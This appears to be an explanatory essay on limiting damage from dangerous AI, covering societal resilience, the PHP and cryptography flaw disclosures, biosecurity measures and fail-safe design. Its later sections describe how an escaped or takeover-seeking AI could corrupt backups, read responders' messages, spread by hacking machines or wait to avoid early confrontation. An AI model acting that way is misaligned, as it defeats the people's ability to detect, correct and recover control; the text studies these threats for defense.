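Better defenses against hackers and engineered viruses would save lives even if nobody managed to align AI or slow it down. Whether these defenses count as damage limitation or prevention depends on which failure people have in mind. Better hospital security, for example, limits the damage from the release of a model that helps criminals hack into hospitals. If the failure is the hack itself, better security is prevention, and only backups and spare generators limit the damage.

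In this section, the failure is that a dangerous AI is already in use, either in criminal hands or outside anyone's control. Catastrophe means mass death from misuse or an irreversible loss of human control. People can limit the damage in three ways:

- They can harden society against misuse, for example by fixing software flaws or stockpiling respirators.
- They can keep the ability to detect an AI failure and recover from it, for example with offline backups and staff who can run a power grid by hand.
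- They can design AI so that a failed attempt at alignment does less harm, which is called fail-safe design.

### From a dangerous model to a disaster

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five stages leading to a disaster. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Alignment and pacing mostly act on the first two stages. Adaptation means reducing the expected harm at the last three, given which capabilities exist and who has them.

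If a terrorist group wanted to use AI to attack a power grid, better detection of intruders and a credible threat of prosecution would make the attack less likely. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance. Defense, such as fixing the flaws the attack relies on beforehand, would make it less likely to succeed. Remedy, such as backup power in hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid, would reduce the harm after the grid fails. If avoidance halved the number of attacks, defense halved the share that succeed and remedy halved the harm from each success, the total harm would fall to an eighth.

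In this framework, resilience is a society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Societies can be slow at this. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

### The argument for making defense central

People who would make damage limitation the main lever against misuse reason as follows:

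1. Once one developer has built a dangerous capability, others can soon reproduce it cheaply.
2. Restrictions on who may build or use such models therefore work only for a while.
3. Some of the people who get the capability will try to do harm.
4. How much harm they do depends on the defenses already in place.

The evidence for the first step is strong. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models anyone can download trail the best American ones by about eight months.

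Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), explains why this undermines permanent restrictions. A government can track whoever is training the most advanced models, because that always takes enormous computing power. But a terrorist needs only a model with a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice make smallpox, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

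Toner therefore proposes making good use of the "adaptation buffer", the time between when people know a capability is coming and when it is widely available. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argued for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They think restrictions can provide a delay of a few months at most. A single discovery that made training cheaper could eliminate even that delay, and the damage would be worse if everyone had relied on the restrictions.

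Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they have fuller access to their own systems. The early years of the internet were much rougher, and 15-year-olds could knock major online stores offline. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default either, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

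The fourth step is weaker in biology. IFP points out that attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment, which take time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that attackers also need materials and laboratories, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can stop some of them by screening orders. As of mid-2025, the measured effect of AI's help to novices was not significant, but models have improved since. Success in computer security is therefore weak evidence that people could adapt to engineered viruses in time.

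Resilience is also hard to organize. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order, but protecting every hospital requires legislators, several agencies and thousands of hospitals to act. Kapoor and Narayanan think this difficulty is why governments have done so little. Because of it, an extra dollar or hour spent campaigning for resilience may also achieve less than we would expect from the technical case alone.

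### The PHP flaws

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to work out an attack that could give a hacker control of any server running PHP. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that a small group kept the attack secret for about ten weeks while preparing a fix that involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code.

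News of the flaws leaked on October 20, when identifiers for them appeared on forums and Calif accidentally published a video of its own attack. PHP's developers released the fix the next day, and website operators around the world took services offline while they installed it. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

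The secret may not have lasted even that long. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempted attacks on October 17, four days before the fix, and mass activity soon after it. Still, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, reports that by December people in the industry were debating whether they had overreacted. The limited damage can't settle that debate, because a successful response and a false alarm would both leave most websites unharmed.

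Defenders had also been warned much earlier. Researchers found several of the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem exploitable. Ferreira (2026) adds in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem all that time. AI turned a bug that people had reasonably ignored into an emergency, so it may no longer be safe to rely on old judgments that a flaw is harmless.

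If criminals had built the attack first, website operators would have had no fix to install. They could have disconnected their sites or left them exposed while PHP's developers wrote one. The developers would surely have hurried, but 10,000 lines of rushed code might have broken many websites or left part of the flaw in place.

After a fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, so defenders need to install the fix before attackers can exploit it. Suppose defenders install it on half of the remaining vulnerable servers every three days. If attackers need 12 days to build an attack from the fix, about 6% of the servers are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts that time to two days, about 63% are still vulnerable.

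### The weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such cryptography takes years to replace. The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly told the US government, and are keeping their methods secret. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

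Outsiders can't say exactly how much warning this gave, because the companies withheld the dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the unconfirmed clues, some of which point to elliptic-curve cryptography, a method that protects much of today's web traffic. The secrecy makes it harder for attackers to copy the work, but it leaves defenders guessing which systems to replace first. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed replacement, which would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems.

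Defenders were lucky that a replacement already existed. People have feared for years that a future quantum computer would break today's cryptography, so the US standards agency, NIST, began looking for alternatives in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. These post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the new weaknesses. In July, after AI had broken a different candidate for a standard, the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could not be a better time for AI to become good at this work (quoted in Willison, 2026).

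The warning therefore sped up a switch that was already under way. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order in June had already brought the federal government's deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks, which it protects, to move faster still. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2015, there would have been no agreed replacement, which took eight years to find.

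Some of the harm may be impossible to undo. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages. Switching to new cryptography protects messages sent afterward, but anyone who recorded earlier messages can keep them until they find a way to decrypt them.

The new standards may not last forever either. In late November, Anthropic published research that weakens some of the mathematics behind two of them. The method poses no practical threat, but the company said it was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. Engineers therefore want systems that let them swap algorithms quickly, which would shorten any later emergency caused by a weak algorithm.

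### Warning time and lead time

A defense helps only if people finish it before attackers get the capability. The lead times for several defenses differ widely:

| Defense | Time from start to finish |
|---|---|
| Fixing the PHP flaws | About 10 weeks |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's faster switch to new cryptography | Up to about 7 months |
| A national program to find and fix flaws in open-source software, proposed by IFP | 3 years |
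| The US government's switch to new cryptography | About 4 years |

Only the first two fit into the eight months by which other models trail the best American ones. If a defense takes 36 months and work starts when the first dangerous model appears, society is exposed for 28 months. If someone predicts the capability and work starts a year earlier, the exposure falls to 16 months. Delaying the capability's spread by a year has the same effect, and doing both cuts the exposure to four months. Toner recommends both ways of lengthening the buffer.

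Forecasting a danger and restricting a finished model have different drawbacks. A forecast withholds no benefits, but people have to spend money on a danger they can't yet see. PHP's developers had two years' notice of the bugs but acted only when someone showed them a working attack. Restricting a finished model withholds its benefits for a while, but defenders can use it in the meantime to search for flaws. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. At that rate they triple in eight months, so defenders with the newest models would have a large advantage over attackers with older ones, if someone installs the fixes.

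Rapid progress could overwhelm this approach. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new kinds of attack, economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis all arrive within a few years. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A company that sells security tools stands to gain from such a warning, but the PHP emergency followed within two months.

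IFP argues that resilience can also reduce the need for delay, because it raises the level of danger at which governments would have to slow AI down. IFP suggests that the government would not have needed to restrict the release of Claude Mythos if defenders had been able to fix new flaws quickly.

### What IFP recommends

IFP expected Chinese organizations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare. Its main proposals for computer security are:

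- **Finding flaws first.** In a three-year program called Operation Patchlight, the people who defend critical infrastructure would get AI security tools and free computing power.
- **Replacing old code.** AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source software into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of flaws. IFP thinks a dedicated organization could do this before 2030.
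- **Sharing evidence of attacks.** Internet, cloud and financial companies would pool data so that they could recognize one AI-run campaign against thousands of targets.

For biological threats, IFP wants Congress to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. It proposes spending $80 million a year to look for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travelers and patients. The government would also stockpile respirators, keep spare factories ready to make vaccines and treatments, and test ways to clean indoor air, such as a type of ultraviolet light.

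Many of these measures work against any pathogen, including natural ones, so they would be useful even if AI never helped anyone build a weapon. This makes them easier to justify than a pause to someone who doubts that AI is dangerous. But they would do little if Congress funded them only after an attack, because vaccine factories have to be built before an outbreak to produce doses in its first month.

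### Why people can't contain a takeover afterward

Recovery requires people who are still in control and can notice the attack, disconnect the network, restore the backups and repair what is broken. Unlike a virus, a superhuman AI that was trying to take control could anticipate what these people will do. It might corrupt the backups first, read the responders' messages, or wait until nobody could stop it. After a successful takeover, it would also control the electricity, factories and communications that any recovery needs. Respirators might protect people during one engineered pandemic, but the AI could then release something else.

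The main advocates of adaptation accept much of this. Toner limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues do discuss losing control to AI decision-makers, and propose that government agencies remove a harmful AI from its role, much as antitrust agencies act against companies. That could work on an AI that runs a business badly, but not on one that the agencies can no longer overrule.

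### Failures that start small

Many losses of control might begin with harms much smaller than a takeover. IFP thinks the most obvious harms would be security incidents such as large-scale data theft. Models have already broken into outside systems during tests. An escaped AI would need computers to run on, and if it had to steal them, the security that stops criminals would also slow it down.

Suppose 100 copies of an AI escape and double in number every week by breaking into more machines. If people notice after two weeks, they have to shut down 400 copies, but after ten weeks there are more than 100,000. If better security slowed the doubling to once every two weeks, there would be only 3,200 after ten weeks. Quick detection and better security therefore multiply each other's effect.

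To recover from such an escape, a company would need backups the AI couldn't alter, records of what it did, and a way to keep working without it. An older model that people trust more might do some of the work. Staff would need to practice doing the work themselves, since people who rely on AI for everything gradually lose the skills.

This reply doesn't apply to a patient AI. A system that understood it would lose an early confrontation would have a reason to avoid one, so the failures that start small would mostly come from weaker or more reckless systems. Stopping those failures is still useful, partly because each one is evidence about what the next might do.

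The value of a defense program depends heavily on the share of takeovers that people could stop early. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and takeover has a 20% chance. A program that halves the risk from misuse and stops one takeover in ten removes 2 percentage points from each, or 4 in total. If no takeover starts small enough to stop, the program removes only 2 points. Alignment research that prevented a quarter of takeovers would remove 5 points, more than the defense program in either case. Someone who thinks misuse is the larger danger would rank the defense program first.

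### Making a failed AI less harmful

Fail-safe design aims to make the outcome less terrible even if people permanently lose control of AI. In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), Lukas Gloor argues that futures in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity could still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. For example, an AI might fill space with lifeless machinery, or it might run vast numbers of simulated minds that suffer. Gloor thinks avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than getting everything right.

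*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) proposes one way that might limit the damage. Suppose an AI cares about human lives, and a hostile AI threatens to torture people unless the first AI gives in. Developers could prepare for this by giving the first AI an extra goal, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. If the first AI minded the sphere as much as the torture, the hostile AI could threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out that threat.

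For the extra goal to work, the AI must respond to threats against the sphere just as it would to threats against people, or the hostile AI will go back to threatening people. The goal must not distract the AI from its ordinary work, and it must survive when the AI retrains itself or builds a successor. The hostile AI also has to know about the goal and believe it is real.

Nobody has shown that developers can meet these conditions in a highly capable system. Fail-safe design also relies on some of the same skills as alignment, since developers who can't reliably give an AI the goals they want may not be able to give it a harmless extra goal either. Partial success could even backfire, because an AI that cared about human minds but not about their wellbeing might create more suffering than one with no interest in minds.
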